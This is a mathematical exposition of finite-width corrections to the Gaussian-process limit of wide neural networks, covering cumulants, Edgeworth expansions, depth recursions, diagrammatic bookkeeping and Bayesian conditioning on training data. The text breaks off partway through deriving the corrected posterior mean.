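# Finite-width corrections to the infinite-width limit of neural networks, and why they grow with the amount of training data

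## The infinite-width limit and what a correction to it is

A neural network passes an input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The width of a layer is the number of units in it. Networks of finite width are hard to analyse because the output depends on the weights in a complicated way. The analysis is much easier at infinite width, where a network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian) and learning from data reduces to linear algebra. Real networks have finite width, so the infinite-width answer is an approximation. Its error depends on the width and the amount of training data.

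### Why a wide random network is Gaussian

The simplest case has one hidden layer of $N$ units. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, the output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function (tanh, say), the vector $w_i$ holds the $d$ weights that feed unit $i$, and $a_i$ is that unit's readout weight. Draw all the weights independently from Gaussians with mean zero, with variance $1/d$ for the hidden weights and $1/N$ for the readout weights. The factor $1/N$ keeps the variance of the output of order 1 however many units there are.

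Now feed the same random network $P$ different inputs and stack the outputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} f(x_1)\\ \vdots\\ f(x_P)\end{pmatrix}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\begin{pmatrix}\phi(w_i\cdot x_1)\\ \vdots\\ \phi(w_i\cdot x_P)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand side is a sum of $N$ independent random vectors with a common distribution. If the activations have finite variance, the multivariate central limit theorem applies, and the vector of outputs becomes jointly Gaussian as $N$ grows; Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, set out the argument in this form. The mean is zero. The covariance between the outputs at two inputs is the kernel,

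$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\big].$$

For some activation functions the average has a closed form. When $\phi$ is the error function (an S-shaped curve much like tanh), Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, give

$$K(x,x')=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2q_{xx'}}{\sqrt{1+2q_{xx}}\,\sqrt{1+2q_{x'x'}}},\qquad q_{xx'}=\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}.$$

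For inputs scaled so that $q_{xx}=1$, the kernel is about 0.46 between an input and itself, 0.22 between inputs 60 degrees apart, and 0 between perpendicular ones.

What does a finite network do differently? Freeze the hidden weights and leave only the readout weights random. The outputs are then exactly Gaussian at any width, since they are linear in the $a_i$, and their covariance is an average over the units the network actually has:

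$$\hat K_{\mu\nu}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x_\mu)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x_\nu).$$

The outputs of a finite random network follow a mixture of Gaussians, one for each value of the random matrix $\hat K$. The entries of $\hat K$ fluctuate around those of $K$ by order $1/\sqrt N$, and these fluctuations are the only source of non-Gaussian behaviour.

Cumulants measure that behaviour. For a random variable $X$ they are the coefficients $\kappa_n$ in

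$$\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{tX}=\sum_{n\ge1}\kappa_n\frac{t^n}{n!}.$$

The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. For a Gaussian the left side is quadratic in $t$, so every cumulant beyond the second vanishes. Cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by $1/\sqrt N$ multiplies its $n$-th cumulant by $N^{-n/2}$. A sum of $N$ such terms therefore has an $n$-th cumulant of order $N^{1-n/2}$. The variance stays of order one, while the fourth cumulant falls as $1/N$ and the sixth as $1/N^2$. The odd cumulants vanish because a readout weight is as likely to be positive as negative. Corrections to the limit therefore come in powers of $1/N$, even though the kernel of a single network fluctuates by $1/\sqrt N$.

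Radford Neal proved the one-hidden-layer result in the mid-1990s, but his proof showed only that a limiting Gaussian process exists and did not give its kernel. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, then calculated the kernel analytically for certain activation functions, which made it possible to predict with an infinite network in time of order $P^3$. Results for deep networks followed some twenty years later. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, applied the central limit theorem one layer at a time, sending each layer's width to infinity before the next, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. Since all layers of a real network have finite width, Matthews and colleagues instead let all the widths grow together, possibly at different rates, for any activation function that grows no faster than linearly. More recent work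 has derived explicit convergence rates using optimal transport and Stein's method, as Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025) describe in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*.

### From the prior to predictions

Everything so far concerns an untrained network. The distribution over functions that random weights produce is the prior. Training data turn it into the posterior, in which each function's prior probability is multiplied by how well that function fits the labels. Suppose each label $y_\mu$ equals $f(x_\mu)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise level. Then

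$$p(f\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\big(y_\mu-f(x_\mu)\big)^2\Big)\;p_{\text{prior}}(f).$$

With a Gaussian prior, the unknown value $f(x_*)$ at a test input and the $P$ labels are jointly Gaussian, and the standard rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on others gives the posterior mean and variance:

$$\bar f(x_*)=k_*^{\mathsf T}\,\Gamma^{-1}y,\qquad \operatorname{Var}f(x_*)=K(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\mathsf T}\,\Gamma^{-1}k_*.$$

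Here $k_*$ is the vector of kernel values between the test input and the training inputs, and $\Gamma=K+\sigma^2 I$ is the regularised kernel. These two formulas give the infinite-width prediction and do not depend on $N$.

Two training points are enough to see them work. Let the kernel be 1 between each input and itself and 0.75 between the two training inputs, and let $\sigma^2=0.25$. Then

$$\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.75\\0.75&1.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Gamma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&-0.75\\-0.75&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

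A test input with kernel values $k_*=(0.9,\,0.6)$ resembles the first training input more than the second. If both labels are $+1$, then $\Gamma^{-1}y=(0.5,\,0.5)$ and the predicted mean at this input is $0.9\times0.5+0.6\times0.5=0.75$. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, then $\Gamma^{-1}y=(2,\,-2)$ and the mean is $1.8-1.2=0.6$. The formula for the variance does not involve the labels, so in both cases the variance falls from 1 before training to about 0.35 after.

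The coefficients in the second case are four times as large because two similar inputs with opposite labels force the function to change quickly, which the prior makes unlikely. For the same reason, the same departure from the infinite-width kernel changes predictions more for some labels than for others. Suppose every entry of a finite network's kernel is 10% too large. With equal labels, the prediction moves from 0.75 to 0.76, a change of about 1%. With opposite labels, it moves from 0.60 to 0.63, a change of about 5%.

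Convergence of the prior does not by itself imply convergence of the posterior. In *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved that, for a fixed dataset and any continuous, bounded likelihood, the exact posterior of the finite network converges to the posterior of the limiting process. They checked this on a small dataset by drawing two million random networks with three hidden layers at each of four widths and keeping each network with a probability equal to its likelihood. They kept 3,187 networks at width 1 and 8,596 at width 1,000, and the mean and covariance of the kept networks approached the Gaussian-process values as the width increased. The method is exact, but it kept fewer than one in two hundred networks even on this small problem, and that fraction drops quickly as the dataset grows.

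Other comparisons are limited in similar ways. Matthews and colleagues sampled finite Bayesian networks by Markov chain Monte Carlo and found close agreement with the Gaussian process on five of six datasets, but sampling took so much computation that they could use only small networks and few data points. Lee and colleagues used image datasets with tens of thousands of examples and found that the accuracy of conventionally trained networks approached that of the Gaussian process as width increased. But two predictors can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many individual outputs.

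### Why Bayesian learning is the usual setting

Most practitioners train one network by gradient descent and never sample from a posterior. The link between the two is a training rule called Langevin dynamics. At each step, move all the weights $\theta$ a little way down the gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$, shrink them slightly (weight decay, of strength $\gamma$) and add Gaussian noise:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_t+\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\big)+\sqrt{2T\eta}\;\xi_t.$$

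Here $\eta$ is the step size, $T$ (the temperature) sets the strength of the noise, and $\xi_t$ is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian numbers. For small steps and long times, the weights settle into the distribution

$$p(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma}{2T}\|\theta\|^2-\frac{1}{T}\mathcal L(\theta)\Big).$$

The first factor is a Gaussian prior on the weights, and the second is a Gaussian likelihood if $\mathcal L$ is the total squared error. *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients* (Naveh, Ben David and colleagues, 2021) gives the prior variance as $T/\gamma$ and the noise level as $\sigma^2=T/2$. To keep the readout variance at $1/N$, the weight decay on the readout layer has to grow in proportion to $N$. The network's output, averaged over a long run, is then the posterior mean.

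That holds only if the run explores the posterior in a reasonable time, and nobody has proved in general that it does. Ringel and colleagues note that the weights may drift slowly through the vast region of near-zero loss. For predictions, it is enough that the average output settles down. Naveh and colleagues found that outputs become uncorrelated with their past values considerably faster than individual weights do. Their formulas for the average output also closely matched trained networks, which is decent evidence that it settles down in the settings they tried.

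Ordinary stochastic gradient descent differs from this process because its noise comes from the random choice of training examples, so the noise depends on the current weights and is stronger in some directions than in others. Practical step sizes are also not small. The Bayesian theory leaves out these effects. (Gradient descent without noise leads to a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel.) In exchange, the Bayesian theory separates the data from the architecture, because the likelihood depends on the labels but not on the width, which enters only through the prior. A finite-width correction to a trained network therefore comes from correcting the prior and then conditioning on the data.

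### The order of limits

All the classical theorems fix the $P$ inputs first and then send $N$ to infinity. The order matters because, when $P$ is larger than $N$, the matrix $\hat K$ can be a poor approximation to $K$ even though each of its entries lies within about $1/\sqrt N$ of the corresponding entry of $K$. Since $\hat K$ is a sum of $N$ matrices of rank one, its rank is at most $N$. With 1,000 units and 2,000 training examples, at least 1,000 of its eigenvalues are exactly zero, whereas the infinite-width kernel typically has no zero eigenvalues. This affects the prediction, which depends on the whole matrix because it involves the inverse of $K+\sigma^2I$.

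Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, make the competition between width and data explicit. The probability of the labels is an integral over every kernel matrix $C$ that the hidden layer might produce:

$$p(y)\simeq\int dC\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,y^{\mathsf T}(C+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det(C+\sigma^2I)-N\,R(C)\Big).$$

The function $R(C)$ is zero at $C=K$ and positive elsewhere. It measures how unlikely random hidden units are to produce $C$ instead of $K$, and the factor $N$ appears because the units are independent. The first two terms come from the data and are of order $P$.

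If $P$ is fixed and $N$ grows, the last term dominates and the integral concentrates at $C=K$ whatever the labels are. In this limit, as Helias and colleagues point out, the hidden weights keep their prior distribution and only the readout weights learn. If $P$ grows in proportion to $N$, the terms stay comparable, so the kernel that dominates the integral can depend on the labels however wide the network is. This proportional limit requires a different calculation. A network with 10,000 units and 50,000 training examples is wide by any ordinary standard, but the theorems for fixed $P$ do not show that it is close to a Gaussian process.

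### Small per example, large in total

Between the two regimes lies the perturbative expansion, a series in powers of $1/N$ around the infinite-width answer. For the mean prediction, in the form that Naveh and colleagues use,

$$\bar f(x_*)=\bar f_{\text{GP}}(x_*)+\frac1N\,\bar f_{1}(x_*)+O\!\left(\frac{1}{N^{2}}\right).$$

The first term is the Gaussian-process formula and the second is the leading finite-width correction. The $O(1/N^2)$ describes the limit of large $N$ with the dataset held fixed, so it doesn't show how the remaining terms depend on the dataset. The coefficient $\bar f_1$ and the coefficients of the later terms all contain sums over the training examples.

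Currency conversion fees have the same structure. If a broker charges 0.1% per conversion and a customer estimates the total cost by adding up the fees, the error in the estimate grows with the number of conversions, even though the fee stays the same. After 10 conversions, the customer estimates that 99% of the money remains, which is almost exactly right. After 100, the estimate is 90% and the true figure is 90.5%. After 1,000, the estimate is that nothing remains, but the customer still has 37%. After 2,000, the estimate is a debt as large as the original sum.

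The customer's estimate is perturbative because it keeps the first term of a series in the fee. The sum of the fees is extensive, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of conversions. The estimate is controlled when the number of conversions times the fee goes to zero, meaning that its error is known to go to zero in that limit. A small fee alone is not enough. With a fee of 0.01% and 10,000 conversions, the customer again ends up with 37% of the money, while the estimate is again zero.

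For a neural network, $1/N$ corresponds to the fee and $P$ to the number of conversions, so the natural first guess for the size of the correction is the load $P/N$. But contributions from different examples can cancel, and the two-point calculation above showed that labels also matter. Naveh and colleagues found that the leading correction to the mean output is negligible both for very small training sets and for large ones on which the Gaussian process's own error falls as $1/P$. The error of the infinite-width prediction therefore has to be estimated for a particular dataset, as well as a given $N$ and $P$.

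## Computing the correction before training

For a network with one hidden layer, we can use the fluctuations of the finite network's kernel $\hat K$ to calculate the exact size of the departure from a Gaussian in a few lines of algebra.

### One hidden layer

Take a single input and write $\phi_i$ for the activation of unit $i$. Given the hidden weights, the output is Gaussian with variance $\hat K=\frac1N\sum_i\phi_i^2$. The average of $e^{tX}$ for a centred Gaussian $X$ of variance $v$ is $e^{t^2v/2}$, so averaging over the hidden weights as well gives

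$$\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{tf}=\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{(t^2/2)\hat K}=\sum_{m\ge1}\frac{\kappa_m(\hat K)}{m!}\Big(\frac{t^2}{2}\Big)^m.$$

The last expression is just the definition of the cumulants of $\hat K$, with $t^2/2$ in place of $t$. Since $\hat K$ is an average of $N$ independent copies of $\phi^2$, its $m$-th cumulant is $\kappa_m(\phi^2)/N^{m-1}$. Matching powers of $t$ on the two sides,

$$\kappa_{2m}(f)=\frac{(2m)!}{2^m\,m!}\;\frac{\kappa_m(\phi^2)}{N^{m-1}}.$$

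The power of $N$ is the familiar one for a sum of independent terms, and Naveh and colleagues state it for every network whose last layer is fully connected. The formula also supplies the constant. For $m=2$ it reads

$$\kappa_4(f)=\frac{3\operatorname{Var}(\phi^2)}{N}.$$

Dividing this by the squared kernel $K^2$ shows whether it is large. The ratio is the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and does not change if the output is rescaled. Let the pre-activation (the weighted sum that enters a unit) have variance $q$. In a linear layer, $\phi^2$ has mean $q$ and variance $2q^2$, so the excess kurtosis is $6/N$. The ReLU activation leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. This halves the averages of $\phi^2$ and $\phi^4$ to $q/2$ and $3q^2/2$, so the variance of $\phi^2$ is $5q^2/4$, five times the squared kernel, and the excess kurtosis is $15/N$. At $N=1000$,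 the excess kurtosis is 0.006 for the linear layer and 0.015 for ReLU.

ReLU is further from Gaussian than the linear case because about half its units are zero at any given input. Averaging over $N/2$ units instead of $N$ doubles the linear figure to $12/N$, and the randomness in how many units are active adds the remaining $3/N$.

These figures assume Gaussian weights, which many software libraries do not use by default. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) points out that non-Gaussian weights add a fourth cumulant of the same order, $1/N$. If the readout weights have excess kurtosis $\gamma$, repeating the calculation gives $\kappa_4(f)=\big[3\operatorname{Var}(\phi^2)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\phi^4\big]/N$. Uniform readout weights have $\gamma=-6/5$, which lowers the ReLU figure from $15/N$ to $7.8/N$. Checking the theory against sampled networks therefore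 requires knowing which distribution the code draws from.

One input can also hide the effect entirely. If $\phi$ is the sign function, $\phi^2$ is always 1, and the output at any single input is exactly Gaussian at every width. The outputs at two inputs are not jointly Gaussian, because the product of the two activations still fluctuates. The full description needs the joint fourth cumulant at four inputs,

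$$\kappa_4(f_1,f_2,f_3,f_4)=\frac1N\Big[\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_1\phi_2,\phi_3\phi_4)+\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_1\phi_3,\phi_2\phi_4)+\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_1\phi_4,\phi_2\phi_3)\Big],$$

where the subscripts now label inputs and all activations belong to the same unit. With all four inputs equal, this reduces to $3\operatorname{Var}(\phi^2)/N$.

### The Edgeworth expansion

Cumulants say how far the distribution is from Gaussian, but conditioning on data requires a density. The Edgeworth expansion builds one by multiplying the Gaussian density by a polynomial. To first order in $1/N$, at one input,

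$$p(f)\approx\frac{e^{-f^2/2K}}{\sqrt{2\pi K}}\left[1+\frac{\kappa_4}{24K^2}\,H_4\!\Big(\frac{f}{\sqrt K}\Big)\right],\qquad H_4(u)=u^4-6u^2+3.$$

$H_4$ is the fourth Hermite polynomial. Under a standard Gaussian, $H_4(u)$ and $u^2H_4(u)$ both average to zero, so the correction doesn't change the total probability or the variance. The fourth moment becomes $3K^2+\kappa_4$, as required. *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (2023) uses this density as a prior and lists the same matched moments, but its printed coefficient is not divided by $K^2$ and so holds only for unit variance.

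For ReLU the coefficient of $H_4$ is $5/(8N)$. Celli (2026) obtains the same value in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*. At $N=1000$ the correction raises the density at zero by about 0.2%, the probability of exceeding three standard deviations by about 4%, and the probability of exceeding four by about 14%. The total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event) is about $0.9/N$, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point at this width.

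*Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes* (Antognini, 2019) tested the shape of the correction on $10^8$ random networks with 128 ReLU units and one input. The gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the Gaussian one closely followed the predicted curve. In a second test, with $10^7$ networks at each of a range of widths $N$ from 8 to 148, the gap shrank as $N^{-1.07}$, slightly faster than $1/N$ because of the narrowest networks.

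For several inputs the same correction takes a compact form, which *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects* (2021) writes with derivatives of the Gaussian density $p_K$. Keeping the leading term,

$$p(f_1,\dots,f_P)\approx\Big[1+\frac1{24}\sum_{\mu,\nu,\rho,\lambda=1}^{P}\kappa_4(f_\mu,f_\nu,f_\rho,f_\lambda)\,\partial_\mu\partial_\nu\partial_\rho\partial_\lambda\Big]\,p_K(f_1,\dots,f_P).$$

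The sum has $P^4$ terms. Each derivative brings down a factor of $K^{-1}$, so directions in which the kernel is nearly singular weigh heavily.

Celli's theorem covers activations that grow no faster than a polynomial and sets of inputs on which $K$ is invertible. Under these conditions, the expansion through the sixth Hermite polynomial has a total variation error of order $1/N^2$, and Celli proves a lower bound of the same order. The sixth-order term is also of order $1/N^2$ (for ReLU its coefficient is $11/(12N^2)$), so stopping at $H_4$ gives the same rate. For a fixed set of inputs, replacing the Gaussian with the corrected density therefore reduces the error from order $1/N$ to order $1/N^2$.

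This is a statement about absolute differences in probability, so the formula can still be inaccurate far out in the tails. For ReLU at $N=1000$, the correction is larger than the Gaussian density itself beyond about six and a half standard deviations. The formula is also not always a probability density. The smallest value of $H_4$ is $-6$, so the bracket is negative somewhere once the excess kurtosis exceeds 4. For one input and ReLU, that happens only at widths of 3 or less, but with many inputs it happens much more easily. Adding more terms does not always help, because Antognini notes that the series is asymptotic. With a fixed number of terms the error vanishes as $N$ grows, but at fixed $N$ the series eventually diverges.

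### Through the layers

A deep linear network, in which $\phi$ is the identity, shows most simply what depth does. Give every hidden weight variance one over the number of inputs to its unit. Given the activations in one layer, each unit in the next is Gaussian, with a variance equal to the mean squared activation of the layer before. So each hidden layer multiplies the mean squared activation by an independent random factor $s_\ell$, the average of $N$ squared standard Gaussians. This factor has mean 1 and mean square $1+2/N$. Given all the hidden layers, the output is Gaussian with variance $K s_1s_2\cdots s_L$, and therefore

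$$\mathbb{E}f^4=3K^2\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}s_\ell^2=3K^2\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)^L,\qquad \text{excess kurtosis}=3\Big[\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)^L-1\Big].$$

The result is exact at every width. The same argument works for ReLU with hidden weights of twice the variance, since the size of the signal again factors out of each layer. Only the mean square changes, to $1+5/N$. At $N=1000$:

| Hidden layers $L$ | Excess kurtosis, linear | Excess kurtosis, ReLU |
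|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.153 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 1.94 |

For large $N$ the linear formula approaches $3(e^{2L/N}-1)$, which depends on depth and width only through $L/N$. A linear network with 50 layers of 100 units has excess kurtosis 5.07, and one with 500 layers of 1,000 units has 5.15. Making a network wider brings it closer to Gaussian only if the width grows faster than the depth. (With training data, the number of examples enters as well, through the combination $LP/N$.)

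If $L$ and $N$ grow together at a fixed ratio, the output at one input does not become Gaussian. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) reviews the known limits. For ReLU, the output tends to a Gaussian variable multiplied by $\exp(-\mu+\sqrt\mu\,Z)$, where $Z$ is an independent standard Gaussian and $\mu=5L/4N$. The fourth moment of that product is $3e^{5L/N}$ times the squared variance, matching the calculation above. Theorems for general activations are much weaker than those for these special cases. Celli's own result allows non-Gaussian weights and any activation with bounded slope, but it proves convergence only if the depth grows no faster than about the cube root of $\log N$.

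Most activations do not let the signal's size factor out, so the distribution has to be followed layer by layer. Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, does this to first order in $1/N$ for any activation. Three quantities describe layer $\ell$: the infinite-width kernel $K_\ell$, the variance $V_\ell/N$ of the random kernel around it, and the shift $S_\ell/N$ of the random kernel's mean. Suppose all hidden layers have width $N$, there are no biases, and the weights after the first layer have variance $C/N$. Define

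$$F(k)=C\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)^2\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,k),$$

the kernel that an infinitely wide layer produces when its pre-activations have variance $k$. At a single input, Yaida's equations then reduce to

$$K_{\ell+1}=F(K_\ell),$$
$$V_{\ell+1}=C^2\operatorname{Var}(\phi^2)+F'(K_\ell)^2\,V_\ell,$$
$$S_{\ell+1}=F'(K_\ell)\,S_\ell+\tfrac12F''(K_\ell)\,V_\ell.$$

The pre-activations of the first layer are exactly Gaussian, so $V_1=S_1=0$. Later layers follow the rules for passing a slightly random number through a smooth function. Each new kernel is $F$ of the old one plus sampling noise from $N$ more units. The slope $F'$ scales the fluctuation from the previous layer, and the curvature $F''$ turns part of it into a shift of the mean. The fourth cumulant at the output is $3V/N$.

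The correction's growth with depth depends mainly on the slope $F'$. Suppose the kernel has settled at a fixed point of $F$. If the slope there is below 1, each layer shrinks the contribution from earlier layers, and $V$ levels off at $C^2\operatorname{Var}(\phi^2)/(1-F'^2)$. If the slope is exactly 1, which is called criticality, every layer adds the same amount and $V$ grows in proportion to $L$. The linear and ReLU networks above are critical. Each layer adds $2K^2$ in the linear network and $5K^2$ in the ReLU network, which reproduces the exact formulas to first order in $L/N$.

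For several inputs, $K$ and $S$ become matrices, and $V$ becomes an array with four input labels, $V_{(12)(34)}$, which gives the covariance between two entries of the random kernel. The derivatives of $F$ become Gaussian averages over the inputs involved. In a 2022 book, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin extended these recursions to the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly a small change in the parameters moves the outputs at two inputs. This kernel also fluctuates at finite width, and its fluctuations correlate with those of the outputs. At order $1/N$, four more four-label arrays describe these fluctuations and correlations, and the tangent kernel's mean also shifts.

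### Diagrams as bookkeeping

Deriving such recursions by hand takes pages of algebra, most of it spent on tracking which units and which inputs coincide. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, replace that algebra with pictures of the kind that particle physicists use for small departures from a Gaussian. Banta and colleagues had already worked out diagrams for pre-activations, and Guillen and colleagues add the tangent kernel. In outline, the rules for getting from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$ are these:

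1. Draw a dot for each quantity in the desired cumulant, with a solid line for a pre-activation and a dotted line for a fluctuation of the tangent kernel.
2. Join the outer lines in pairs. Each junction carries a factor $1/N$ and sends one inner line down to layer $\ell$, labelled with a product of activations or their derivatives at a single unit.
3. End the inner lines on blobs. A blob stands for a Gaussian average, taken with the infinite-width kernel, of everything attached to it, and all its lines must belong to the same unit.
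4. Connect different blobs through a four-legged vertex, which stands for one of the already computed arrays of layer $\ell$.
5. Sum over all units and inputs that remain unlabelled, and add up every diagram of the required order in $1/N$.

The recursion for $V$ shows how to count powers of $N$. Four pre-activations pair up at two junctions, which together give a factor of $1/N^2$. If both inner lines belong to the same unit, they end on one blob and the sum over units gives a factor of $N$, so the total is of order $1/N$. This is the fresh noise $C^2\operatorname{Var}(\phi^2)$. If they belong to different units, there are about $N^2$ pairs, but the two blobs are correlated only through the previous layer's $V_\ell/N$, so the total is again of order $1/N$. This is the inherited term $F'^2V_\ell$. No other diagram contributes at this order.

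The diagrams make it harder to miss a term, but they do not change the answer or extend the range in which the expansion holds. Guillen and colleagues prove that their rules reproduce the known recursions at order $1/N$ and extend to every order when vertices with more legs are added. They also used the rules to derive a recursion, with five diagrams, for the first correction to the mean tangent kernel. They had not found this recursion in earlier work.

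One of their results is that the mean tangent kernel between an input and itself has no finite-width correction at any order if multiplying the activation's input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number, as with ReLU and leaky ReLU. The mean output kernel between an input and itself has no correction either. The one-input recursion shows why at first order, because $F(k)$ is proportional to $k$ for these activations, so its curvature is zero and $S$ stays zero. The kernel of an individual ReLU network still fluctuates around the mean, which causes the excess kurtosis of $15/N$. Between two different inputs, the mean kernel also shifts, because the kernel depends nonlinearly on the angle between them.

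To check the calculation, Guillen and colleagues solved the recursions numerically for a network with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, and compared the results at the fourth layer with averages over up to a million random networks. At widths above about 20, the corrected kernels agreed closely with the sampled ones, while the infinite-width values differed visibly. Numerical integration takes the most computation, since a general activation requires Gaussian averages in up to four dimensions for every set of four inputs.

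### From a few inputs to many

All the small numbers so far describe the output at one input or a few. A training set has thousands of inputs, so the relevant distribution is the joint distribution of the outputs at all $P$ of them.

Rigorous bounds on the distance to the Gaussian limit have improved quickly in their dependence on the width $N$. For a single input, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the total variation distance is at most a constant over $N$, with a matching lower bound. For several inputs, they proved only a $1/\sqrt N$ bound, in a weaker distance that compares probabilities of convex sets. That bound also includes a factor polynomial in the number of inputs. They conjectured that the true rate was $1/N$, and *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (2025) proved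 this rate in total variation for any fixed number of inputs.

The constants in these bounds grow quickly with the number of inputs $P$. In Celli's Edgeworth paper, the bound for the plain Gaussian approximation to a single output contains the factor $\binom{P+3}{4}$, which is about 4.4 million for 100 inputs, divided by the square of the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. That eigenvalue is often tiny when two inputs are similar. Celli's bound for general weights is explicit in every parameter and contains $P^{P+6}$. For ten inputs this factor alone is $10^{16}$, and since the bound falls as $1/\sqrt N$, offsetting the factor takes a width of $10^{32}$. Such theorems establish the limit at fixed $P$, but their bounds are almost useless for a real dataset.

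How much of that growth is real, and how much comes from the methods of proof? A linear network with one hidden layer gives a clean answer. Its output is $f(x)=\big(\sum_i a_iw_i\big)\cdot x$. Given the readout weights $a$, the vector in brackets is Gaussian with covariance proportional to $|a|^2$. The whole random function is therefore a Gaussian one multiplied by a single random number $|a|$, whose square has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$. For $P$ linearly independent inputs, the Edgeworth correction works out as

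$$\frac{p(f)}{p_K(f)}\approx1+\frac{1}{4N}\Big[(R^2-P-2)^2-2(P+2)\Big],\qquad R^2=f^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}f.$$

Under the Gaussian, $R^2$ has mean $P$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2P}$, so the correction is typically of order $P/N$. When $P$ is large but well below $N$, the total variation distance is about $P/(4N)$. With 1,000 units and 100 inputs, the distance is 0.025, which is far below the general bounds but about 70 times the value at one input. Once $P$ exceeds $2N-2$, the corrected density is negative for some outputs.

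The distance grows with $P$ because more outputs give a more precise estimate of $|a|^2$, with a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/P}$. When $P$ is much smaller than $N$, this error is much larger than the variation of $|a|^2$ between networks, so the outputs look Gaussian. When $P$ is much larger than $N$, the estimate is precise enough to show that $|a|^2$ is not exactly 1, and the distance approaches its maximum of 1.

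Bounds in transport distance, which measures how far one must move the values of one random function to turn it into another, need not grow with the number of inputs. Eldan (2021), in *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes*, uses such distances to compare entire random functions, with bounds that do not deteriorate as inputs are added. Favaro and colleagues also use them for entire functions, with rates as slow as $N^{-1/8}$, and *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) uses them in work on passing from finitely many inputs to functions. In the linear example, multiplying a Gaussian function by $|a|$ changes every value by the same small proportion, about 2% at $N=1000$, however many inputs there are. The two random functions are therefore close in value at every input, yet easy to tell apart from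 enough outputs. Bayesian learning multiplies the prior density by a likelihood that becomes more sharply peaked with every label, so closeness in value alone does not guarantee that the two posteriors are close.

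## Computing the correction after training on data

The Edgeworth expansion gives a corrected prior. To make predictions, we condition this prior on $P$ labelled examples. Naveh and colleagues derived the resulting predictions to first order in $1/N$ for any network whose last layer is fully connected.

Some notation keeps the formulas short. The indices $\mu,\nu,\rho,\lambda$ run over the training examples from 1 to $P$, and a star marks the test input. The fourth cumulant of the outputs is of order $1/N$, so let $U=N\kappa_4$, which does not shrink with width. $U_{\mu\nu\rho\lambda}$ is its value at four training inputs, and $U_{*\mu\nu\rho}$ its value at the test input and three training inputs. $\Gamma^{-1}_{\mu\nu}$ is an entry of the inverse matrix. Two vectors appear throughout:

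$$\tilde y=\Gamma^{-1}y,\qquad \beta=\Gamma^{-1}k_*.$$

The Gaussian-process mean is $\beta^{\mathsf T}y$, so $\beta_\mu$ is the weight of label $\mu$ in the prediction. The entry $\tilde y_\mu$ is the Gaussian process's residual at $x_\mu$ (the label $y_\mu$ minus the fitted value) divided by $\sigma^2$, so it is large where the infinite-width network fits a label badly.

### Conditioning the corrected prior

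Each label is the network's output plus independent Gaussian noise, and Gaussian noise has no cumulants beyond the second. The labels therefore have covariance $\Gamma$ instead of $K$, but the same fourth cumulant as the outputs. The joint density of the labels and the test output $f_*$ is

$$p(y,f_*)\approx\Big[1+\frac1{24N}\sum_{a,b,c,d}U_{abcd}\,\partial_a\partial_b\partial_c\partial_d\Big]\,p_G(y,f_*).$$

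Here the indices $a,b,c,d$ run over the $P$ training inputs and the test input, $\partial_\mu$ and $\partial_*$ are derivatives with respect to $y_\mu$ and $f_*$, and $p_G$ is the joint Gaussian at infinite width.

To get the posterior mean, multiply by $f_*$, integrate over $f_*$ and divide by $p(y)$. The terms differ in how many derivatives act on $f_*$:

- With no such derivative, the integral gives $\beta^{\mathsf T}y$ times the Gaussian density $p_\Gamma(y)$ of the labels. If all four derivatives act on $p_\Gamma$, the division by $p(y)$ cancels the term. If one acts on $\beta^{\mathsf T}y$, it leaves a factor $\beta_\lambda$ and three derivatives of $p_\Gamma$.
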